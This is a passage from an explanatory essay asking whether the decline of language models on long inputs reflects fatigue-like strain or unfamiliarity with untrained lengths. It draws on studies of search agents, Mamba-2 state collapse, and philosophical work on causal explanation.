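Two further results fit an effect that comes from the text in the context. First, Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and shorter histories worked better. Shortening the history works for a running total because only the last total matters, but it would fail on a task that depends on early details. Second, models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two given numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs, so repetition did little harm to accuracy when there was no running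 total to maintain.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before each answer, behaved differently. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. They also suggest that the effect may disappear because the system removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the thinking they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

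Asking a model to check its work was less effective. Gemma models that rechecked their earlier totals did better at first, but the checking used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The running total is an artificial task, so the researchers also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

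### Search agents that give up early

Agents that search the web build up long records of their own attempts, many of them unsuccessful. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents had up to 100 turns to run searches, open pages and submit an answer.

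The researchers classified how these runs ended by the result and the reasoning just before it. Longer runs more often ended with the agent giving up or submitting a wrong answer that it was openly unsure of. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, these two endings accounted for 45 to 58 percent of runs, depending on the model. No run on that benchmark ended because the agent reached the turn or context limit, so the agents stopped while they still had room to continue.

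This looks more like human fatigue than anything in the running-total experiment does. Question difficulty probably explains part of the pattern, since hard questions lead to long runs and may also make the agents give up. But the same endings were common among failed runs on easier questions, including ones that the model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

Xia and colleagues also had another model label each step of a run as struggling if it showed repeated failure or no progress. Runs with more struggling steps were more likely to end inconclusively than other runs of similar length. Longer runs were also more likely to end inconclusively than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps. Neither comparison holds the question fixed, so question difficulty could contribute to both results.

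Telling an agent to carry on, up to twice per run, barely reduced the rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp, which fell from 58.2 to 57.8 percent for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4 to 53.0 percent for Qwen3.5. Shortening the context had a much larger effect. The table shows the BrowseComp results when the system did this each time the context reached 32,000 tokens.

| | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls per run |
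|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, full context | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 28 |
| GLM-4.7, old search results deleted | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 46 |
| GLM-4.7, context summarised | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 63 |
| Qwen3.5, full context | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5, old search results deleted | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 41 |
| Qwen3.5, context summarised | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |

When a summary replaced the full record, the agents almost never gave up and made more than twice as many tool calls. Many ran out of turns instead, but overall accuracy rose by 12 to 15 percentage points. So at least some of the original runs had ended too early.

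This recovery doesn't establish strain, because the reset also shortens the input and removes the record of failure. Deleting old search results leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place, including its remarks about getting nowhere, while a summary replaces that reasoning too. Many more runs still ended inconclusively with deletion than with a summary. This fits Xia and colleagues' view that traces of failed searching discourage the agent, though the two methods also leave contexts of different lengths.

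An experimenter could separate the effects of length and discouragement by keeping the record equally long but replacing the failed searches with neutral or successful ones, as Sinha and colleagues did with sums. Xia and colleagues didn't do this, and their study doesn't show how many long, unsuccessful searches the models' training included. The models may therefore have been unfamiliar with such records, even though the records fit well within the context window.

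### State collapse in recurrent models

In the running-total and search experiments, the text is enough to account for the decline. Recurrent models offer a different possibility, because they don't keep a separate key and value for each past token. Each recurrent layer compresses everything it has read into a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes. For each new token, the layer fades the old state slightly and adds something new:

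*h*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *h*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the state after token *t*, *u*(*t*) is what the layer writes for that token, and *α*(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. Later predictions depend on earlier text only through the state, so if earlier processing damages the state, the model can't go back to the original tokens.

This seems to happen in Mamba-2, a recurrent model. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested versions trained on 8,000-token sequences. All but the smallest could retrieve a five-digit number almost perfectly from texts up to that length. Accuracy was poor or zero beyond 16,000 tokens.

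Limited memory alone would not produce this result. A model that gradually forgets should lose the earliest text and still remember what it has just read, but these models also failed when the number was in the most recent part of the text. Chen and colleagues point out that the model would do better if it kept only the last 8,000 tokens. Reading the earlier text makes it worse at using the later text, which is very close to what accumulated strain means.

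The failure is called "state collapse". In the 370-million-parameter model, the values in some parts of the state grew sharply once the text passed the training length. A few extreme values caused most of the growth, and when the layer rescaled its output, they reduced the other values to almost nothing.

The model had hardly learned to discard information from the affected parts of its state. After 8,000 tokens, they still retained more than 80 percent of what they had stored from the first token. If a layer kept exactly 80 percent after 8,000 tokens and wrote the same amount for every token, its state would be about three times as large at 32,000 tokens as at 8,000, and would level off at five times its size at 8,000. In the real collapse, the amount the layer writes also begins to grow, but this simplified calculation shows how a state can keep changing well beyond the lengths covered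 in training.

The content of the text mattered little. Collapse occurred with ordinary documents and with a prompt of only line breaks, so it doesn't require difficult or confusing material. Chen and colleagues add that models closer to the threshold for collapse may fail on only some prompts.

The proposed cause of the collapse is a state that is too large for the training length. If everything in an 8,000-token text fits into the state, a model can do well in training without learning what to discard. Two experiments support this. In one, a model trained on 512-token sequences showed no collapse early in training but developed it later, while its results on short texts improved. In the other, each state size had a training length above which collapse no longer occurred, and that length increased in proportion to the size of the state.

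Chen and colleagues also prevented the collapse without further training. One method makes the layer forget faster and write less, and another shrinks the state whenever it grows too large. A third subtracts the contribution of older text:

*h*(*t*) − *c* *h*(*t* − *r*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the old state that has survived the last *r* tokens. The result contains only what the layer wrote during those tokens. With each of these methods, prediction error stayed under control beyond 64,000 tokens. The recent text was the same as before, so removing or limiting what remained from earlier processing was enough to restore the model's predictions. This is some of the most direct evidence for a strain explanation in the study of long inputs.

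### States that training never covered

The same failure also fits the unfamiliarity explanation. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the unexplored-states hypothesis in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. A model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens is exposed only to the states that arise within 2,048 tokens of an empty start. Longer inputs lead to other states, and the model has never learned to make predictions from them.

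To show how earlier text interferes, they compare the model's prediction after a full text with its prediction when the first *t* tokens are missing:

*R*(*t*) = ½ Σ |*q*(full text) − *q*(text from *t* onwards)|

The sum runs over every possible next token, and *q* is the probability the model gives to that token. A value of 0 means the missing tokens made no difference, and 1 is the largest possible difference. In the models that failed on long texts, removing the earliest tokens changed the prediction a great deal, even though tokens thousands of positions back should rarely matter much in ordinary text.

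Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then trained Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training. They still used pieces of 2,048 tokens, but started each piece from a non-empty state, using four kinds of starting state. The table shows the effect on prediction error in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
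| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise matched to real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state from an unrelated text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

Training worked better when the starting states were closer to those the model reaches on long texts. With 500 training steps, starting from states taken from unrelated texts extended the usable length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

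One could object here too that the training builds endurance. The borrowed states carry over from one training step to the next, and the researchers reset them to empty only 10 percent of the time. A typical starting state therefore carries traces of around ten earlier texts, or some 20,000 tokens, so the model may in effect be practising on long input. The matched noise avoids most of this problem because the researchers sampled it from a simple statistical distribution, so no particular state came from earlier text. It still greatly improved the two smaller models, which shows that they needed to become familiar with such states but didn't need to reach them by reading.

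The size of the state is also a poor measure of damage. In the original 130-million-parameter model, the values in the state were almost twice as spread out at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048. After training with borrowed states, the state was larger than before at almost every position, yet the model handled long texts well. If a large state were harmful in itself, this model should have done worse. But its state no longer shifted much after the training length, so later states resembled ones it had already processed.

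Because a model can predict well without using distant text, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that require using it. They fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter model with matched noise on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and it retrieved a five-digit number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. Copying improved less. Small models that learned to copy strings of 50 to 100 symbols got 27 percent of the symbols right on strings of 300, compared with 47 percent for models trained with borrowed states.

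In models such as Mamba-2, accumulation and unfamiliarity describe the same event. Earlier processing changes the model's state, and the model then handles the next passage worse than a fresh copy that reads only that passage. But the changed state does harm because training never covered it, and a short period of training on similar states removes most of the harm. Whether this failure counts as fatigue depends on how fatigue is defined, so more measurements of Mamba-2 won't settle it.

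It is less clear how far this applies to other language models. A transformer with ordinary attention has no fixed-size state that later tokens can overwrite. Hybrid models such as Olmo Hybrid have such states, but their attention layers can still attend to individual earlier tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu leave hybrids to future work, so their results don't show whether the attention layers would compensate for a recurrent state that has drifted out of range.

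## Whether unfamiliarity rules out fatigue

In Mamba-2, unfamiliarity and a fatigue-like loss occur together, so evidence for unfamiliarity is not always evidence against fatigue, though for some failures it can reasonably be treated that way.

### The exclusion argument

The reasoning behind the temptation has four steps:

1. A model fails on a long input because its training included few or no inputs like it, and this explains the failure completely.
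2. A failure with one complete explanation has no second, independent explanation.
3. Accumulated strain would be a second, independent explanation.
4. So strain played no part in the failure.

None of the researchers discussed so far makes this argument. The closest published argument is from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who wrote about whether a person's reasons and brain physiology can both explain the same behaviour. *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* (McIntyre, 2002) quotes his principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". The argument about language models also depends on the words "complete" and "independent", which Kim did not define in general but clarified through particular cases.

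In Tang and colleagues' tests, renumbering Llama 3 8B's positions recovered nearly all of the performance it had lost at 16,000 tokens but less than half at 128,000. Someone who accepts the exclusion argument could therefore claim that unfamiliarity explains nearly all of the failure at the shorter length, but not at the longer one.

Independence is a bigger problem. Training affects what a finished model does only through the weights. If *y* is the output, *x* the input, *w* the weights and *H* the whole history of training, then

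*p*(*y* | *x*, *w*, *H*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*)

For a given input, training affects a model's output only through the weights, and strain would have to act through the same weights. If those weights let small errors grow as the text goes on, they do so because of training, so strain and training would not be independent causes.

The equation also shows that the argument would rule out the mechanisms that explanations based on unfamiliarity need. Training can't affect a run directly, so any such explanation needs something in the run that causes the failure. For example, at distances beyond the training length, a pair of dimensions rotates to an unfamiliar angle and produces a stray attention score. If a complete explanation in terms of training ruled out strain, it would also rule out the stray score.

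Kim considered explanations that depend on each other, and held that if one is reducible to the other, there is only one explanation. Applied here, this view would make strain part of the explanation from training rather than rule it out.

Philosophers also dispute the general principle. McIntyre objects that people often have good reason to explain the same event at several levels of description. In *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, Gibb argues that the principle relies on a further claim about how to count explanations, and that both ways of defending that claim are implausible.

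A more modest argument doesn't need the principle. If renumbering the positions of the same tokens restores nearly all of a model's accuracy, we have no reason to attribute that failure to strain. This is a good argument about Llama 3 at 16,000 tokens, but it doesn't apply to failures that remain after renumbering.

### Causes that set up a failure and causes that set it off

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which people easily confuse. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has this effect.

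Dretske used the distinction in his 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it. The friend might have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

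Another of their examples is closer to a trained model. A rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, because pressing it earns food only while the light is on. Later, the light triggers the press through some state in the rat's brain. The training explains why that state leads to a press and not to some other movement.

Training plays a similar part in a language model. It explains why the weights respond badly to 25,000 blank spaces, while the spaces in a particular prompt trigger the failure. Explanations that cite the training and explanations that cite the prompt may therefore both be correct.

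Biologists have had arguments of this kind. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, such as the effect of day length on a bird's hormones, from ultimate causes, such as the advantage that led migration to evolve. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues recount in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011) that Mayr thought biologists could have avoided "many heated arguments" by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. In their depiction of Mayr's view, earlier generations make no further difference to a trait once the animal's genes and environment are given. The equation above describes a model in much the same way.

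Mayr would probably not have applied the distinction to language models, because he said in an interview on Web of Stories that living things always have both kinds of cause and inanimate matter has only one. Dretske's version of the distinction fits better. Training isn't natural selection, but it shapes a model's later responses according to earlier results, as conditioning does in a rat.

The distinction is harder to apply when behaviour alters its own causes. Laland and colleagues point out that migration is a simple case, because birds don't change the seasons by migrating. Earthworms, however, change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects how later worms evolve. An ordinary run of a language model is like migration, because it doesn't change the weights. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is more like the earthworm case, because the model learns from its own attempts.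 A model that tends to give up early would get less practice with long runs, so its training and its own activity could both cause a later failure.

Separating the two kinds of cause leaves strain possible but is not evidence for it. A shortage of long training texts could lead to failure in more than one way. A model might handle distant tokens badly however little it has processed, as it does when an experimenter inserts a gap in the position numbers. Or it might never have learned what to discard, so that each passage leaves it less able to handle the next, as in Mamba-2. Only the second model suffers from strain, because it gets worse as it reads. Unfamiliarity and fatigue therefore compete only as explanations of what happens during the run, and even then each could explain part of a drop in performance.

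Kim's critics often make this reply to the exclusion argument, saying that the two explanations explain different things. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, argue that none of the standard versions of the reply entirely succeeds. It is easier to defend for language models. In Kim's cases, a person's reasons and brain state seem to compete to produce the same behaviour at the same time, whereas a model's training ends before the run begins and affects the run only through the weights.

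### An ability blocked or an ability never learned

Another argument that unfamiliarity rules out fatigue is that fatigue blocks an ability the model has, while unfamiliarity means the model never had it. A tired translator still knows Mandarin and will translate well again after resting, but someone who never learned it will fail even when rested. If this distinction is right, no failure can be due to both.

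Linguists call this the difference between competence and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in real situations. The sentence "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit squeaked" follows the rules of English, but many readers would need to write it out to understand it. Chomsky attributes the difficulty of such sentences to memory limits and other features of use, not to gaps in knowledge of grammar.

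Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, mainly ones that classify images. Firestone advises allowing for whatever might be hiding an ability and seeing whether the failure persists. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats, so they seem to have the knowledge, and poor control of their hands may have hidden it. A chimpanzee that can't speak might only lack the right vocal tract. But when researchers taught one sign language, it learned some words and short phrases and never mastered the grammar, so it probably did lack competence in language.

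Renumbering a model's positions is a similar test. STRING, one such method, greatly improved Qwen2 72B's score without changing the weights or the text. The model must therefore already have had much of the ability to use that text, which weakens the claim that it had never learned to use long inputs.

It doesn't support fatigue, though, because performance can suffer for many reasons other than tiredness. The sentence about the rat is hard even for a well-rested reader. Chomsky's opening list of conditions that disturb performance includes memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention, but not fatigue. A model with position numbers it can't interpret is more like someone wearing the wrong glasses, who would be helped at once by the right pair, however long they had been reading.

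Whether unfamiliarity rules out fatigue also depends on how narrowly we define the ability. Qwen2 could use much of a 128,000-token text when the distances between tokens were familiar, but it did much worse with the text's actual distances. The model therefore had the ability if we define it as using a long text, but had it only weakly or not at all if we define it as using evidence 120,000 positions back. Since the same failure can involve both an ability the model has and something it never learned, the argument from competence no longer rules out a combination of fatigue and unfamiliarity.

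Improvement after further training is harder to interpret. Firestone describes image classifiers that labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture did not predict the label, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape all along, but their training had never required it. But the new training changed the weights, so it may have created the ability instead of revealing it.

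The same doubt applies to LLaMA 7B, whose usable window reached 8,192 tokens after 200 steps of training with interpolated positions. That seems too little training to teach retrieval from scratch, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability. STRING's gain is stronger evidence because it required no training.

Some failures fit neither fatigue nor unfamiliarity. Firestone reports that nine image networks were at or near chance when judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, although they could easily tell whether two objects touched. Allowing for differences between people and machines didn't explain this failure. The closest parallel in long-context research is the model that Men and colleagues trained from scratch with a very small RoPE base. Its limit probably came from the position formula rather than from fatigue or unfamiliarity.

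Human experience is only a limited guide here. Unfamiliar work can tire people faster, as when an hour in city traffic exhausts a learner driver but barely tires an experienced one. But a lorry driver with twenty years' experience still tires on a ten-hour shift. If models were like people in this respect, training on long inputs would delay their decline but not prevent it.

In people, a night's sleep helps to separate fatigue from unfamiliarity, because a learner wakes up rested but still inexperienced. Restarting a model doesn't separate them, because it clears the context, which removes any fatigue and also returns the model to a familiar sequence length.

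### What would count as fatigue

The broad definition of a fatigue-like reading could cover almost any bad effect of text the model has already processed. Four conditions, based on ordinary tiredness, would make the comparison more precise. They are a proposal, not an established standard:

- Earlier activity causes the loss.
- The loss grows with the amount of activity.
- The loss spreads to tasks other than the one that produced it.
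- Rest removes the loss, with no further training.

Unfamiliar positions don't meet the condition for fatigue about earlier activity, because a gap in the position numbers harms performance even when the model has read very little. The early jump in the Fatigue Index doesn't meet the condition about amount. Wrong sums that lead to more wrong sums would count as fatigue only if they also harmed a different task that came next, such as a translation. Missing knowledge doesn't meet the condition about rest.

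The table applies the conditions to two kinds of model.

| Condition | Transformer with fixed weights | Mamba-2 beyond its training length |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier activity causes the loss | Sometimes, through text the model has written | Yes, through the state left by earlier reading |
| Grows with the amount | Content often matters more | Yes, once the text is long enough |
| Spreads to other tasks | Little evidence either way | Probably |
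| Rest removes it | A pause does nothing, but deleting text can help | A pause does nothing, but trimming the state helps |

The case for fatigue in the transformer is weak. A large amount of neutral text barely reduced performance in Liu's retrieval test, and errors in the history reduced performance in Sinha and colleagues' test even though they added no length.

The way attention works also rules out most forms of strain. Suppose a transformer reads 30,000 tokens of filler, and an experimenter then blocks all later tokens from attending to them. If the later tokens keep the same distances as in a short prompt without the filler, both from one another and from any earlier text they can still attend to, the model processes them as it would in the short prompt, apart from rounding. This follows from the arithmetic, so no experiment is needed. Any harm from earlier activity must therefore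 come through keys and values that later tokens can still attend to.

Attention dilution meets several of the conditions for fatigue. It tends to grow with the number of tokens, it can affect any task that relies on a few of them, and it goes away when the extra tokens are removed. But if the evidence came before the filler, its stored keys and values are unchanged, and the extra tokens only compete with it for attention. Dilution therefore does not involve the wearing down that fatigue usually suggests.

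Mamba-2 comes closer to fatigue, because its performance clearly drops as a result of processing earlier text. The drop probably isn't limited to one task, since the model gets worse at both predicting ordinary text and retrieving a number. However, its performance doesn't decline steadily from the first token.

A little training removes most of this failure, but that doesn't disqualify it as fatigue, since people build endurance too.

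Of the conditions, rest fits both models worst. If the system pauses for an hour between two tokens, neither a transformer's stored keys and values nor Mamba-2's state changes, so the model continues exactly as it would have without the pause. The nearest equivalent to rest is deleting part of the context or replacing it with a summary, which helped the search agents that Xia and colleagues studied. This is more like forgetting than resting, and the model can lose information it needs.

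Models also differ from people in that their state can be copied. A developer can take the stored keys and values, or the recurrent state, from one machine and load them into a fresh copy of the model on another. The fresh copy will have the same difficulty even though it has done no work. So for software, "earlier activity" has to mean the activity that produced the state, whichever copy carried it out.

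### A two-by-two test

Researchers could measure the effects of distance and added text separately by testing every combination of the two. Each prompt would contain the evidence for a problem, followed by the question. In the "many tokens" condition, they would put 30,000 tokens of ordinary, neutral text before the evidence. In the "far" condition, they would add 30,000 to the position numbers of the question, so that the evidence seemed 30,000 tokens further back. With both changes, the highest position number would be a little over 60,000, which should be well within the model's training length.

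The accuracies below are invented. They show the pattern that each explanation predicts, in percent.

| Cause of the loss | Few tokens, near | Few tokens, far | Many tokens, near | Many tokens, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar distance | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Added tokens (strain or dilution) | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Both, acting separately | 90 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Both, each making the other worse | 90 | 60 | 70 | 15 |

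An ordinary long-input test compares only the short prompt with the long one (the first and last columns of figures). A fall from 90 to 60 could come from distance alone, from added tokens alone if they did more harm than in this example, or from both. The two middle columns make it possible to distinguish these causes.

To find out whether the two effects simply add up, researchers could calculate the interaction:

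*I* = *A*(few, near) − *A*(few, far) − *A*(many, near) + *A*(many, far)

Here *A* is the accuracy in each condition. If the two causes act separately, *I* is 90 − 60 − 70 + 40, which is 0. If each makes the other worse, *I* is −25. A clearly negative result would mean that added tokens do more harm when the distance is unfamiliar, much as unfamiliar work tires people faster.

A small interaction would be hard to interpret, because it can appear even when neither cause affects the other. Suppose the model keeps two thirds of its correct answers at the greater distance and seven ninths with the added text. If the two causes act independently on each answer, accuracy with both is 90 × 2/3 × 7/9, or about 47 percent, and the interaction is +7. With 1,000 different questions in each condition, random variation alone would also often move *I* by up to about 5 points in either direction.

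The model in this experiment should also have trained on texts with gaps in their position numbers. Otherwise the gap itself might lower accuracy, as it probably did in Liu's retrieval test.

If accuracy fell when the researchers added tokens but kept the evidence near, the cause could be strain or dilution. To tell them apart, the researchers could record the evidence's keys and values in the short prompt and use them to replace those computed after the filler in the long prompt, rotating the keys to match their new positions. If accuracy recovered, reading the filler had damaged how the model stored the evidence, which is about the closest thing to strain that can happen when a transformer reads a prompt. If it didn't recover, the more likely cause would be dilution, with the filler competing for attention.

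### Three positions and what each costs

Full exclusion is the view that once unfamiliarity explains why models fail on long inputs, fatigue has no place in the explanation. None of the researchers cited here defends it. The view leads to clear practical advice, which is to train the model better on long text. But it relies on a disputed principle about explanation, and a defender would have to deny that processing earlier text harms Mamba-2's later predictions. A defender could limit the claim to transformers, and to failures that almost entirely disappear when the model is given familiar positions. The claim would then be much more plausible, but it would amount to the modest argument that those failures give no sign of strain.

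Compatibility is the view that training can leave a model prone to a failure that strain then causes. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's explanation of recurrent models has this structure, although they describe it in terms of unexplored states, not fatigue. A loose version of the view is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can attribute any remaining loss to strain and, if more training removes it, reply that the model has built up endurance.

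To make the view testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what results would count against strain. One would be that performance on a demanding task doesn't drop when 30,000 tokens of neutral text are added and the evidence stays close. Another would be a drop that depends on the added text's content and hardly at all on its length.

Marwah and colleagues use "cognitive fatigue" descriptively and warn that taking the term literally could mislead people about what models are. Fatigue in this sense is compatible with unfamiliarity, since the mechanisms they list for fatigue include RoPE's difficulties in long contexts. They also list dilution, errors that compound from step to step, low numerical precision and the settings that control how the model chooses its next token.

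A descriptive term can be useful for monitoring, because an alarm may work whatever the cause. With a single threshold on the Fatigue Index, Marwah and colleagues' alarm switched on or off 19 to 21 times per answer. They reduced this to about 1.5 times by having it switch on at 0.50 and off only at 0.40. This makes the alarm steadier but doesn't show that it switches on at the right moments.

But the term "fatigue" doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Rescaling the positions might correct a RoPE failure, but it wouldn't reduce rounding errors. When Marwah and colleagues compared 16-bit arithmetic with coarser 4-bit arithmetic, drift and attention to the prompt hardly changed, but entropy fell further with 4 bits. This is weak evidence, because they reconstructed the 4-bit entropy curve from reported statistics after a plotting error. If the result is right, compressing a model's weights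 could raise its fatigue score even if the training data, the input and the amount of text processed stayed the same.
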